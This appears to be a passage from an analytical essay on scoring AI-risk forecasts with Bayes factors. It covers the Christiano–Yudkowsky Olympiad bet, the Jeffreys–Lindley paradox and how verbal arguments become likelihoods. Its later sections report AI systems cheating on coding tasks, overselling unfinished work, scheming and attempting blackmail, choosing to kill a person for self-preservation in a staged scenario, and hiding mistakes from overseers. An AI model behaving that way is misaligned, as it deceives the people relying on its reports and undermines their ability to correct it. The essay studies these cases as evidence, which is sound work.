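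Christiano's factor of two comes from treating forecasters as gamblers whose wealth measures their credibility. Suppose each starts with 1,000 points and they bet against each other at a price of 12% for gold, midway between their forecasts. If they size their bets by the Kelly rule, a standard formula, each man's wealth is multiplied by the probability he gave to the actual outcome, divided by that outcome's price. If there is a gold, Yudkowsky ends with 1,333 points and Christiano with 667, a ratio of two to one. If there isn't, they end with 955 and 1,045.

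The arithmetic is right, but it applies to the two numbers, and an onlooker usually cares more about the models of AI behind them. Christiano accepted this. He described the bet as a few hours of his own thinking against a few hours of Yudkowsky's, moved the claim about weights to a footnote, and said it would be reasonable not to update much.

We can put the objection into the formula. Suppose an onlooker thinks there is a probability $q$ that the two figures really follow from the two men's models, and that otherwise both models imply 12%. The Bayes factor between the models when gold arrives is then

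$$\frac{0.16\,q + 0.12\,(1-q)}{0.08\,q + 0.12\,(1-q)}$$

With $q = 1$ this is 2, and with $q = 0.5$ it is 1.4, or about half a bit. The commenter's 1.05 corresponds to a $q$ of about 0.07. That seems low for two people who had argued about AI for years, but a value near 1 is hard to defend given Christiano's account of the bet. He had never worked on automated theorem proving, and he described the question as mostly a brute test of one intuition about it.

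Another participant believed that most people working in deep learning would have gone higher than 16%. Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more contrarian position. If a typical researcher would have said 30%, the gold result favours that researcher's forecast over Yudkowsky's by 0.9 bits. Yudkowsky's win is evidence for his forecast over Christiano's, but not that he foresaw progress better than the field did.

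### The same medal in 2021 and in 2025

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the gold medals revealed little about what AI could do. It used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The ratings run from 5 for the easiest problems to 50 for the hardest. Five of the 2025 problems rated 25 or lower, which had happened only once before since 2000, and the sixth rated 50. Google had already announced in May that a model had solved a problem rated 30 from the American olympiad, and its specialised system AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. The five problems the 2025 models solved were therefore no harder than ones AI had already solved, and the one they failed was harder than any of those. Epoch AI did see progress in reliability, since the models got only one submission per problem and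 left no logical gaps in five proofs.

Predicting the July 2025 result can still merit a bit, even if little was new by then, because Yudkowsky and Christiano made their forecasts before most of the relevant progress. A list that Mowshowitz quotes gives the median predicted year for an AI gold medal as 2043 in July 2021, 2029 in July 2022 and 2026 by July 2024. On Manifold, the probability was 82% in May 2025, then fell to 45% a few days before the contest. Gold carries about 1.2 bits of surprise for someone who gave it a 45% chance, and 3.6 bits for someone who still gave it 8%.

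The chain rule reconciles the two assessments. Suppose, for simplicity, that an AI could win gold only if systems first reached the level they had attained by early July 2025, and that both men would then have given gold a 45% chance. Christiano's original 8% implies a probability of about 18% that systems would get that far (0.18 × 0.45 = 0.08), and Yudkowsky's 16% implies about 36%. Yudkowsky then gains his full one-bit advantage when systems reach that level, and the medal adds nothing. So Epoch AI can be right that the contest was uninformative to those who had followed the field, even though the progress leading up to it favored Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's. This fits what Christiano wrote on Manifold before the contest, that public progress in AI mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

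Awarding one bit for the 2021 forecast and further bits for the intermediate news that led to the medal would be double counting. One can score the original forecast against the final outcome, or score a series of updated forecasts step by step, but the second score already includes the first.

A forecaster's score also depends on which question is being scored. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, a discussion on LessWrong, quotes a forecast that Greg Burnham of Epoch AI made before the contest. He gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, almost all of it because the problems might be easy. The problems were easy, but general language models won gold, and Burnham said he hadn't expected them to improve at proofs so soon. He would have scored well on whether an AI would win gold, but on which kind of AI would win, he may have scored worse than someone less confident about the medal.

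### When the scores don't simply add

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk with 169 experts and superforecasters, people with proven forecasting records. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on 38 questions whose answers are now known, a much longer record than one bet. Participants, and superforecasters especially, underestimated AI progress, including language models' scores on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

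It is tempting to count those three surprises separately. Suppose one forecaster had given each high score a 40% chance and another had given each 10%. Multiplying the three ratios gives 64 to 1, or six bits. But better language models raise all three scores together, so the first high score should have made both forecasters expect the others. If they would then have given 80% and 60% to the second, and 90% and 80% to the third, the Bayes factor is

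$$\frac{0.4}{0.1} \times \frac{0.8}{0.6} \times \frac{0.9}{0.8} = 6$$

or 2.6 bits. The simple sum more than doubles the evidence because it treats one underlying surprise as three.

The tournament's record lacks the conditional forecasts needed for the right calculation. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants stopped updating on 31 October 2022. A forecaster who can't update may score worse than her hypothesis deserves. In the audit example, a forecaster who couldn't update her 50% would have scored as though she gave three passes a probability of 1/8, although her beliefs gave them 1/4. Forecasts made years ahead also overlap, since one breakthrough in 2024 can affect every question that closes in 2025 or later. *The diachronic Bayesian* (2023) develops a betting procedure for testing predictions made several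 steps ahead, where the one-step method doesn't apply directly.

Unanswered questions also leave gaps in the score. Christiano invited Yudkowsky to bet on the hardest problem, but Yudkowsky has no recorded probability for it, so Christiano's 96% on "no" can't be scored against his. If Yudkowsky had given 8% to "yes", Christiano would have gained only 0.06 bits on him, so the missing forecast makes little difference here. Over a long series, though, a forecaster could protect his total by answering only when he expects to do well. Comparing two people only on the questions both answered removes the missing terms, but a forecaster can still benefit from having chosen which questions to skip.

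Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, giving zero probability to an event that then happens outweighs any number of good forecasts. Christiano's first reaction was that gold by 2025 was totally out of reach, and he raised his estimate only after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. If he had published 0.1%, the medal would have put him 7.3 bits behind Yudkowsky, and at 0% the gap would have been infinite.

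Even a correctly calculated total may not bear on the dispute about catastrophe. Mikhail Samin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, bet in 2023 that AI was more than 70% likely to win Olympiad gold by 2027. He also said he was more than 70% confident that AI would kill everyone. His success on the first forecast suggests some skill at predicting AI progress, but an optimist who expected fast progress could have made the same bet. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions. This result gives little reason to prefer either group's estimate of long-term risk.

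Besides promising Yudkowsky credit, Christiano estimated how a gold medal would change his confidence in two larger claims. It might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, a Bayes factor of 2. It might also raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", an abrupt jump to very powerful AI, from 30% to 50%, a factor of 2.3. His list included no such figure for catastrophe.

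## How much does the penalty depend on the width of the prior?

Christiano and Yudkowsky each named a percentage for an Olympiad gold medal, so scoring their bet took only a division. A hypothesis with an open parameter doesn't imply a percentage until someone decides how widely to spread its prior over the parameter's possible values. Two critics who choose different widths can get different Bayes factors from the same data, and may even disagree about which hypothesis the data favour. Statisticians have argued since 1957 about an extreme case called the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox.

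### One result and four Bayes factors

Suppose an AI company wants to know whether a new training method changes how long its agents work before they break a rule. It already knows the average time under the old method. It runs $n$ agents trained with the new method and finds that the average has changed by $\bar{x}$ minutes. If individual agents' times have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then $\bar{x}$ has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$.

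Let $\theta$ be the true change. Under hypothesis $H_0$, $\theta$ is exactly zero. Under $H_1$ there is some change of unknown size, and the prior for $\theta$ is a bell curve centred on zero with variance $\tau^2$. So $H_0$ implies that $\bar{x}$ will vary around zero with variance $\sigma^2/n$, from sampling noise alone. $H_1$ adds the uncertainty about $\theta$, for a total variance of $\sigma^2/n + \tau^2$. If we define $r = n\tau^2/\sigma^2$, the second variance is $1 + r$ times the first. Let $z$ be the observed average divided by its standard error. Dividing one probability density by the other gives the Bayes factor in favour of no change:

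$$B_{01} = \sqrt{1+r}\;\exp\left(-\frac{z^2}{2}\cdot\frac{r}{1+r}\right)$$

The exponential shrinks as the observed average moves away from zero, which counts against $H_0$. The square root grows with the width of the prior, which counts against $H_1$.

If the standard error is one minute and the observed change is 2.58 minutes, then $z = 2.58$. Most journals would call this result statistically significant, because a result at least this far from zero would occur about 1% of the time if the method made no difference.

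| Prior standard deviation $\tau$ | $r$ | Bayes factor for no change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 | 0.27 | 3.7 to 1 for a change |
| 10 minutes | 100 | 0.37 | 2.7 to 1 for a change |
| 100 minutes | 10,000 | 3.6 | 3.6 to 1 for no change |
| 1,000 minutes | 1,000,000 | 36 | 36 to 1 for no change |

The data favor $H_0$ once $\tau$ exceeds about 28 minutes. A prior with a $\tau$ of 1,000 minutes gives only a 0.4% chance to a change of less than five minutes in either direction, so it predicts the observed change of 2.58 minutes even worse than $H_0$ does.

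Width matters much less if everyone already accepts that the method changed something and wants to know by how much. People with a $\tau$ of 10 and of 1,000 would both estimate about 2.6 minutes, but they differ by a factor of nearly 100 on whether there was any change. Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, notes that this can surprise people who mostly use Bayesian methods for estimation, where the prior's influence usually fades as data come in.

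### Lindley's version and Bartlett's

A larger sample or a wider prior increases $r$. Harold Jeffreys noticed the effect of sample size in 1939 but thought it would rarely matter in practice. Dennis Lindley showed in 1957 how large it could be. If $z$ stays at a fixed significant value while the sample grows, the Bayes factor in favour of $H_0$ grows without limit. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, gives an example with $z = 1.96$ and 16,818 observations. A conventional test rejects $H_0$ at the 5% level, but a Bayesian who starts with even odds and a prior as wide as the spread of a single observation ends up 95% sure that $H_0$ is true. He also cites a test of extrasensory perception with a p-value of 0.003 and a Bayes factor of 12 against the ability existing.

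Later in 1957, M. S. Bartlett pointed out that Lindley, who had spread the prior evenly over an interval, should have multiplied his Bayes factor by the interval's length. Doubling the interval doubles the odds on $H_0$, which in Bartlett's words makes its probability "much more arbitrary". People often conflate Bartlett's point with Lindley's. Villa and Walker (2015), in *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, credit Lindley with showing that an infinitely wide prior always leads to $H_0$, but according to Robert, Lindley's paper never clearly explains the difficulty with such priors.

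The difference matters for AI forecasts, because more data can resolve Lindley's version. Lindley holds $z$ fixed as the sample grows, so the observed effect shrinks and the samples do not contain the same evidence. Robert argues that $z$ would not stay fixed. If there is a real effect, $z$ keeps growing and both methods eventually reject $H_0$. Suppose the company ran four times as many agents and again found an effect of 2.58 minutes. The standard error would halve, $z$ would be 5.16, and the data would favor even the person with a $\tau$ of 1,000 minutes over $H_0$ by about 300 to 1.

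In Bartlett's version, the data stay the same and only the claim gets wider. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) explains that a large enough effect will favour $H_1$ at any fixed width, but any fixed data will favour $H_0$ if the width goes to infinity. Disputes about AI risk are usually closer to Bartlett's version, because they involve few relevant observations and the people who hold the views have rarely stated a width.

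Robert doesn't find the result paradoxical. Someone completely undecided about the size of the effect has given no usable alternative to zero, so we shouldn't choose his alternative. This seems right, but it means the width has to reflect what the person actually believes. A critic can't widen another person's prior to 1,000 minutes and then count the resulting 36 to 1 against that person.

### How finely to divide the outcomes

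Critics of verbal views can do much the same thing without mentioning a prior. Suppose a pessimist writes that advanced AI will depart from its makers' intentions in ways they did not foresee, and a rival had given a probability of 0.5 to what then happens. One critic reads the pessimist as spreading his probability evenly over ten outcomes, so that he gave the actual one 0.1 and loses by 5 to 1. Another reads him as spreading it evenly over a thousand, and he loses by 500 to 1. The two readings differ by 6.6 bits. By choosing the reading, the critic has chosen the penalty. An optimist who writes that society will adapt is open to the same treatment. (Both readings also assume that the writer meant to spread his probability over these outcomes, when he may have had nothing to say about them.)

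One safeguard is to score both sides on the same outcomes. Suppose we divide each of the ten outcomes into a hundred more detailed ones. If the rival put 0.5 on the broad outcome and had no view about the details, he gave each detailed version of it 0.005. The pessimist gave each 0.001, so the ratio is still 5 to 1. The pessimist loses by 500 to 1 only if the rival put 0.5 on a single detailed outcome. A critic fails to use the same outcomes if he scores his own side on whether AI stays broadly obedient and the other side on the exact way in which it disobeys.

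This doesn't settle what "evenly" means, because the broad outcomes may contain different numbers of detailed ones. A finer division can therefore also make the penalty smaller. If 300 of the thousand detailed outcomes are versions of the broad outcome that occurred, an even spread over the thousand gives that outcome a probability of 0.3, and the pessimist loses by only 1.7 to 1.

MacKay faced the same choice with his number sequence, where the data favoured "add $n$" over the cubic rule by forty million to one. He restricted the cubic's coefficients to fractions because the cubic family would have given the sequence an infinitesimal probability if they could be any real numbers. With the smallest ranges for the numerators and denominators that still contain the right coefficients, "add $n$" wins by 1.4 million to one. With ranges ten times as wide as MacKay's, it wins by about 29 billion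 to one. MacKay accepts such assumptions because he thinks inference is impossible without any, and in his example no reasonable choice would change the winner. But verbal views about AI seldom differ by factors of a million, and a lead of 5 to 1 can easily depend on how the critic divided the outcomes.

### Narrowing the prior after the result

The holder of a view can cheat in the other direction, by narrowing her prior after seeing the result. Suppose she had expected the training method to matter but would have accepted a change of 100 minutes either way as typical. The Bayes factor then favors "no change" over her view by 3.6 to 1. After seeing the result, she says she really meant a change of about 2.6 minutes, give or take half a minute. With that prior, the Bayes factor favors her view by 25 to 1, so she has gained 6.5 bits without predicting anything.

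In *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) tuned a prior to data automatically. They fitted a flexible curve to the first 50 of 100 data points. In one version, a small neural network set the prior's average curve, and they adjusted the network to maximize the marginal likelihood. The resulting prior closely matched the 50 points, but its predictions for the remaining points were wrong and very confident.

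Lotfi and colleagues complain that calling Occam's razor automatic makes it seem safe to keep searching for a model with a higher marginal likelihood. The razor makes this safe only if the prior probability is divided among all the adjusted priors that the network could have produced, as it is among the fixed coins in Yudkowsky's example. Someone who reinterprets her own words rarely counts the other reinterpretations she could have chosen.

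### Ranges, bounds and defaults

If nobody recorded a width in advance, a critic can report the Bayes factor for a range of widths. In the training example, the data favour a change if plausible values of $\tau$ lie between one and ten minutes, but they are inconclusive if 100 minutes is also plausible. Jefferys and Berger's analysis of Mercury was convincing because the data clearly favoured Einstein's theory at every width. The drawback is that the result is often inconclusive when the range is wide enough, and someone still has to choose where the range ends.

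One can also ask how well the best possible alternative would have done. No prior for $\theta$ can do better than one concentrated on the observed value, and for that prior the Bayes factor is

$$B_{01} = \exp(-z^2/2)$$

with no $\tau$ in it. At $z = 2.58$ this is 0.036, so the data cannot favour a change by more than 28 to 1, whatever anyone believed beforehand. Cousins gives values from 0.61 at $z = 1$ to under four in a million at $z = 5$. If we allow only bell curves centred on zero, the most favourable one has $1 + r = z^2$, and the limit falls to about 6.6 to 1.

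The bound limits a verbal view's advantage to 2 to 1 over an optimist who gave 0.5 to what happened. This is useful for showing that a claim of success is exaggerated, but because the bound leaves out the Occam factor, it can't show that a vague view did badly.

A third approach is to agree on a standard width, or on a rule for finding one. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) constructs priors that are indifferent to sample size, and shows that they make the Bayes factor independent of it. Such a default prevents critics from choosing a width to suit themselves, but it may not match what any pessimist or optimist believes. There is also no agreed default. Cousins writes that James Berger and José Bernardo, two of the most prominent "objective" Bayesians, recommend fundamentally different ways of testing hypotheses.

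Fractional methods let the data help to set the width. They use a small share $b$ of the evidence to turn an infinitely wide prior into a usable one, and compare the hypotheses on the rest. In the training example, this gives

$$B_{01} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{b}}\,\exp\left(-\frac{z^2}{2}(1-b)\right)$$

which is the original formula with $1 + r$ replaced by $1/b$. Using 1% of the evidence gives 0.37, the same as choosing a $\tau$ of about ten minutes. Using a ten-thousandth of it gives 3.6, and the verdict flips again. The critic no longer chooses a width, but the choice of $b$ does exactly the same work.

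### Scoring only the later forecasts

Lotfi and colleagues propose a related measure, the conditional marginal likelihood. They drop the first $m - 1$ log scores from the chain rule's sum and keep the rest:

$$\sum_{i=m}^{n} \log \Pr(e_i \mid e_1, \dots, e_{i-1}, H)$$

A vague hypothesis that learns quickly loses most of its score at the beginning, so ignoring the early results can help it a great deal. In the company audit example, ignoring the first nine audits would put the vague forecaster ahead of her rival after the tenth straight pass instead of the 34th.

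One of their experiments used 100 noisy points from a curve made of waves at nine frequencies. They compared a model that allowed all nine frequencies with one that allowed only three. With more than 50 points to learn from, the nine-frequency model predicted new points better, but the marginal likelihood favoured the three-frequency model until there were 297 points. The conditional version, which used 85 points for learning and scored predictions of the other 15, strongly favoured the nine-frequency model. The width of the prior caused this disagreement. When they gave the nine-frequency model a prior that kept the higher frequencies small, its predictions were almost the same, but it scored well on both the marginal likelihood and the conditional version.

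They also compared 25 neural networks for classifying images. A higher marginal likelihood tended to go with higher accuracy on new images when the priors on the networks' weights were narrow, but with lower accuracy when the priors were wide, even though the width itself had little effect on accuracy. Part of this reversal may be due to the approximation they used, which penalises networks for having many parameters. A higher conditional marginal likelihood went with higher accuracy under both narrow and wide priors, except among the largest networks, which were overconfident.

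The new measure also depends on two arbitrary choices, the cutoff $m$ and the order of the data. Averaging over many orders removes the dependence on order for exchangeable data, but AI forecasts come in only one order. And the measure doesn't prevent people from adjusting a prior to fit the observations being scored.

Andreas Kirsch has questioned how much it adds. In *Bayesian Model Selection* (2023), he argues that Occam's razor is ambiguous about how to combine many data points, so it can't single out one of these measures as correct. In a longer reply, *On Bayesian Model Selection*, published by the machine-learning conference ICLR, he reports that the first version of Lotfi and colleagues' neural-network experiments mistakenly computed a simpler measure, the average error on held-out data. They corrected this in their second version, and Kirsch did not think the mistake undermined their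 conclusions. But the simpler measure still predicted accuracy on new images better than theirs did. In his own test with three regression models, the marginal likelihood did not identify the best predictor. The conditional version, using half of the available data for learning, identified it only after four-fifths of the data had come in.

These results don't show that the marginal likelihood is the wrong way to compare AI risk views. Lotfi and colleagues think it is right for testing fixed hypotheses. They don't regard its sensitivity to the prior as a defect, because it measures how well the prior predicted the data. They object to using it to decide which model will predict best after training. Similarly, an onlooker who wants to know whose forecasts to trust next year can reasonably ignore a pessimist's vague statements from 2005 if his recent forecasts have been good. But Barnett and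 colleagues say Yudkowsky and Soares failed to anticipate language models. To judge that claim, the onlooker needs the early record, which the conditional marginal likelihood leaves out.

### Gelman's objection

Andrew Gelman objects to the comparison itself. In his exchange with MacKay, he said he disliked calculations that assign a coefficient, for example, a 60% probability of being exactly zero. He would rather keep the coefficient in the model and shrink its estimate towards zero. He also quoted the statistician Radford Neal, who thought that if a simple model beats a complex one, we should look for a better complex model that captures whatever made the simple one succeed.

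MacKay supported his reply that honest Bayesian modelling applies the razor anyway with the example of fitting a curve that has unlimited parameters and one further setting for how wiggly it is. Wigglier curves would fit the data more closely, but the inference favours a moderate setting. Gelman was happy to call that Occam's razor, but he still objected to the discrete comparisons and worried that people use the razor as an excuse to set parameters to zero.

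MacKay's answer shows that the penalty doesn't require comparing two separate models, but it doesn't justify the comparisons that Gelman disliked, which are also the ones that the prior's width distorts most. The calculation for the training method gave "exactly no change" its own share of prior probability. *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) mentions the alternative of replacing the exact value with an interval and using a single prior for everything. With that approach, the probability that the true change is under half a minute in either direction is about 2% whether $\tau$ is ten minutes or a thousand.

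This works only if there is no particular reason to believe the effect is zero. Cousins points out that physicists often do believe a null hypothesis is true to far greater precision than they can measure, and that spreading its probability over a tiny interval would not remove the paradox. Few people believe that a training method has exactly no effect on behaviour, so Gelman's approach seems better for questions like that. If pessimists and optimists disagree about how often AI systems will resist correction, an onlooker can estimate the rate without first deciding between the camps. But human extinction either happens or doesn't, and getting its probability from that rate requires a model connecting the two.

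## How can a verbal argument about AI risk be turned into probabilities for evidence?

"AI systems will develop goals that their makers did not intend" has no likelihood until somebody decides how probable it makes a particular observation. People usually skip this and ask whether the news seems to fit the argument. Translating an argument into likelihoods takes six steps:

1. State the claim and name a rival.
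2. List the possible outcomes before looking at the result, in enough detail that the claim and the rival differ about them.
3. Write down the other assumptions that affect the outcome, such as what kind of system it concerns, how capable the system is and how its makers trained it.
4. Under each set of assumptions, give every outcome a probability on the claim and on the rival.
5. Average these probabilities, weighting each set of assumptions by how probable it is.
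6. Ask the people who hold each view to correct the numbers for their own side.

The fifth step produces a marginal likelihood, with sets of assumptions in place of the values of an open parameter.

Suppose a pessimist claims that AI systems will hide their mistakes from overseers once they are capable enough to get away with it, and an optimist claims that they rarely will. A laboratory is about to test whether a new model hides its mistakes. Both people think there is a 50% chance that the model is capable enough to get away with it. If it is, the pessimist puts the chance of concealment at 60% and the optimist puts it at 10%. If it isn't, both put the chance at 5%.

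The test finds no concealment. The pessimist's likelihood for this result is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.675, and the optimist's is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.925, so the pessimist loses 0.45 bits relative to the optimist. If the model was too weak, the result favors neither of them, because both gave it 95% in that case. But the pessimist's 0.675 already includes that possibility, at the weight he gave it beforehand. On his own numbers, the result lowers the probability that the model was capable enough from 50% to 30%, which is still too high for him to ignore the test. To recover the full 0.45 bits, he needs separate evidence that the model was weak.

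The sixth step works best before the result is known. A pessimist who inflates his probability for concealment at that stage is penalized more if the model turns out to be honest. Once he knows the result, he can change the number without penalty.

### Six cases of misbehaviour

In an online appendix to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of AI misbehaviour. They write that the list looks just like what an "alien drives" theory predicts, and they contrast this with a theory they attribute to AI companies, that it is easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues answer that every item on the list is distinctly human. They point out that Hitler was a real person, so a chatbot that imitates him has not shown an alien drive.

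Yudkowsky and Soares compare the hypothesis that AIs have alien drives with the hypothesis that AIs are easy to make nice, while Barnett and colleagues compare alien drives with human ones. Both could be right, because the cases could be most probable if AIs have human drives, less probable if they have alien drives, and least probable if they are easy to make nice.

The table gives probabilities for the three hypotheses in the order alien, human, nice. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody who holds any of the three views has approved them.

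| Case on the list | At least one such case | A more specific outcome | Probability of that outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 schemed and attempted blackmail | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.95 | Agents take drastic steps to gain lasting power outside staged tests | 0.30 / 0.10 / 0.01 |
| Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a hypothetical scenario | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.95 | Models often make the same choice when their survival is not at stake | 0.30 / 0.10 / 0.02 |
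| Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.95 | Agents often cheat on hard tasks but seldom on easy ones | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.10 |
| xAI's chatbot Grok became antisemitic and called itself "MechaHitler" | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.95 | A mild instruction from the maker is enough to cause something like this | 0.30 / 0.30 / 0.05 |
| ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.95 | Flattery returns in most later models despite training against it | 0.40 / 0.40 / 0.05 |
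| Chatbots drove users to delusion, psychosis and suicide | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.95 | Chatbots from different companies share an obsession that people rarely have | 0.30 / 0.03 / 0.02 |

The second column is nearly the same for all three hypotheses because people use chatbots so much. Suppose AIs are so easy to make nice that a chatbot misbehaves badly in only one conversation in a million. The chance of at least one bad case in ten million conversations is still

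$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10^7} \approx 0.99995$$

Researchers who stage scenarios can also keep changing them until some model does something alarming. The 0.95 in the table allows for the chance that nobody would have found a case of a given kind. Even if we treat the six items on the list as independent, together they favour alien drives over easy niceness by only (0.99/0.95)⁶, or 1.28 to 1, which is about a third of a bit. The list provides no evidence for alien drives over human ones, or the reverse.

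The list also came from people looking for misbehaviour. A critic could compile six cases of chatbots being unexpectedly kind, and finding them would be nearly certain under all three hypotheses too.

### What rates and patterns add

Barnett and colleagues also say that the behaviours on the list are rare, and this claim about rates could carry more weight. Most chatbots that people talk to are not wildly antisemitic. But the rate depends heavily on which tasks one looks at. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe would see almost none of this. The post reports it mostly on larger and harder tasks and on tasks that a program can't easily check, and says that cheating is quite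 common when agents work on very difficult tasks for a long time.

METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported a similar pattern in its *June 2026 progress report*. Agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or appear to complete them, but outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power.

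These findings bear on two rows of the table. Frequent cheating on hard tasks favours both alien and human drives over easy niceness by 5 to 1, or 2.3 bits. The absence of known power-seeking has a probability of 0.70 under alien drives, 0.90 under human drives and 0.99 under easy niceness, so it favours human drives over alien ones by about 1.3 to 1 and easy niceness over alien drives by 1.4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for the two rows puts alien drives ahead of easy niceness by 3.5 to 1 and behind human drives by 1.3 to 1. On these numbers, the evidence supports Yudkowsky and Soares when alien drives are compared with easy niceness, and Barnett and colleagues when they are compared with human drives.

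The second result depends on an assumption about capability. S.K., a commenter who annotated the Mechanize essay line by line, replied that no known model could take over or live independently of people, so a model that tried would gain nothing. Someone who accepts this would lower the 0.30 for alien drives to perhaps 0.02, and the absence of power-seeking would then hardly count against that hypothesis. The assumption is reasonable for the models of 2025, when S.K. replied. Anyone who keeps using it should say which abilities would make it false, because otherwise they can attribute every year without power-seeking to the models' weakness.

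S.K. also gave an example that Barnett and colleagues' human drives explain poorly. OpenAI's GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and had users post messages about it on Reddit. According to S.K., two of Anthropic's Claude models share the interest in spirals. Under the last row of the table, this example would favour alien over human drives by 10 to 1, more than everything else so far. But S.K. chose the example after seeing it, and somebody who thinks the models picked up spirals from human mystical writing would give it a probability much higher than 0.03 under human drives.

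In the case of Grok, S.K. objected to Barnett and colleagues' argument that strange behaviour under hostile prompts is weak evidence about future systems. The prompt that allegedly triggered Grok's behaviour came from an employee of its maker and only told it not to avoid well-supported politically incorrect claims. If this account is right, the "mild instruction" outcome in the table occurred, which favours alien drives and human drives each by 6 to 1 over easy niceness.

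It is less clear how much the risk of catastrophe depends on whether AIs have alien or human drives. Barnett and colleagues argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to them. S.K. answered that if AIs have human drives, aligning them could be as hard as stopping Germans from embracing Nazism. Someone could be sure that AI drives are human and still need a separate argument about what beings with those drives would do with far more power than any person has had.

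### Did anyone predict an unhelpful GPT-4?

Matthew Barnett had questioned MIRI's record two years before the Mechanize essay. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), he argued that OpenAI's GPT-4, released that year, was evidence that alignment was easier than MIRI's researchers had thought.

Barnett's argument distinguishes understanding human values from specifying them and from caring about them. An AI understands human values if it knows what people want. Specifying them means producing an explicit function that ranks outcomes roughly as people would, which MIRI called the value identification problem. An AI cares about human values if it tries to bring about the outcomes people want. Barnett accepts that MIRI never expected advanced AI to lack understanding of human values, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about them. He claims that MIRI thought specifying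 them would be hard, and that GPT-4 had come close to solving this problem because people could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer.

He quotes several older texts in support. In an essay by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for his mother to be far from a burning building, and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Soares used an example from the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. In 2016, Soares had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

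In what Barnett admits is a rough caricature, MIRI's researchers reply that they were always talking about getting an AI to care. He cites a later statement by Soares that most of the alignment problem is pointing powerful cognition "at anything at all", and that choosing the target is a smaller part. Barnett thinks the older texts show that MIRI's researchers expected both parts to be hard.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, made the same complaint in 2023 in terms of likelihoods. He argued that if specifying human goals is laborious and fragile, it should have been very hard to get GPT-4 to help people. He granted that this prediction was not certain, but said that people would have counted it as evidence for the argument if GPT-4 had been hopeless at helping, so its success has to count as evidence against the argument. One respondent denied having made that prediction, and said that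 a description in 2019 of how OpenAI would train GPT-4 would have been enough to predict its behaviour correctly. Another participant admitted being surprised that simple training on human ratings worked so well.

Suppose the rival view, that ordinary training conveys human goals well, gave a helpful GPT-4 a probability of 0.9. If Turner assigns the pessimists' probability, he might choose 0.2, and the evidence would favor the rival view by 4.5 to 1, or 2.2 bits. If the respondent assigns it, it might be 0.85, and the evidence would favor the rival view by only 1.06 to 1, or less than a tenth of a bit. These figures are invented, since neither person gave any. Everyone involved agrees about how GPT-4 behaves, and they disagree almost entirely about what the pessimists' view implied.

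The respondent's figure also limits how much an unhelpful GPT-4 could have supported the pessimists. Assigning a probability of 0.85 to a helpful GPT-4 leaves 0.15 for an unhelpful one, compared with the rival's 0.1. A GPT-4 that flooded rooms would then have favored the pessimists by only 1.5 to 1. Someone who defends the view this way can't also present the broom as a forecast that would have impressed everyone if it had come true.

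Old texts can narrow the range a little. We could show Soares's talk to people who know nothing about GPT-4 and ask how likely they think, based on the talk, a 2023 AI would be to fill a cauldron without flooding the room. They might say 0.5, since the talk is about much more powerful systems, and the loss would then be 1.8 to 1. An onlooker who can't choose between Turner's reading and the respondent's can average the two probabilities to get 0.525, which gives nearly the same loss.

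Both sides also tend to leave out an assumption about timing. Barnett suspects that MIRI's researchers expected AI to understand language only just before AGI, when it would be too late to use this ability for alignment. Rob Bensinger of MIRI confirmed that he and Yudkowsky had not expected such language ability so early. In 2010, Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence.

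Suppose MIRI gave early language understanding a 10% chance and, if it came, gave helpfulness a 60% chance. The combined probability is 0.06. A rival who also gave early language understanding 10%, but then gave helpfulness 90%, has a combined probability of 0.09. That is only 1.5 times as high, because the 10% is common to both and cancels. Bensinger's concession therefore counts heavily against MIRI when the comparison is with people who expected capable language models by 2023. On the question of values, it counts very little against MIRI when the comparison is with people who were just as surprised by those models.

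Barnett suggested a way to avoid repeating the argument. He said he might bet against anyone who doubted that AI systems would soon distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people do, once the two sides had agreed on a precise version of the question. Both would then have had to write down their likelihoods in advance.

### A prediction about agents

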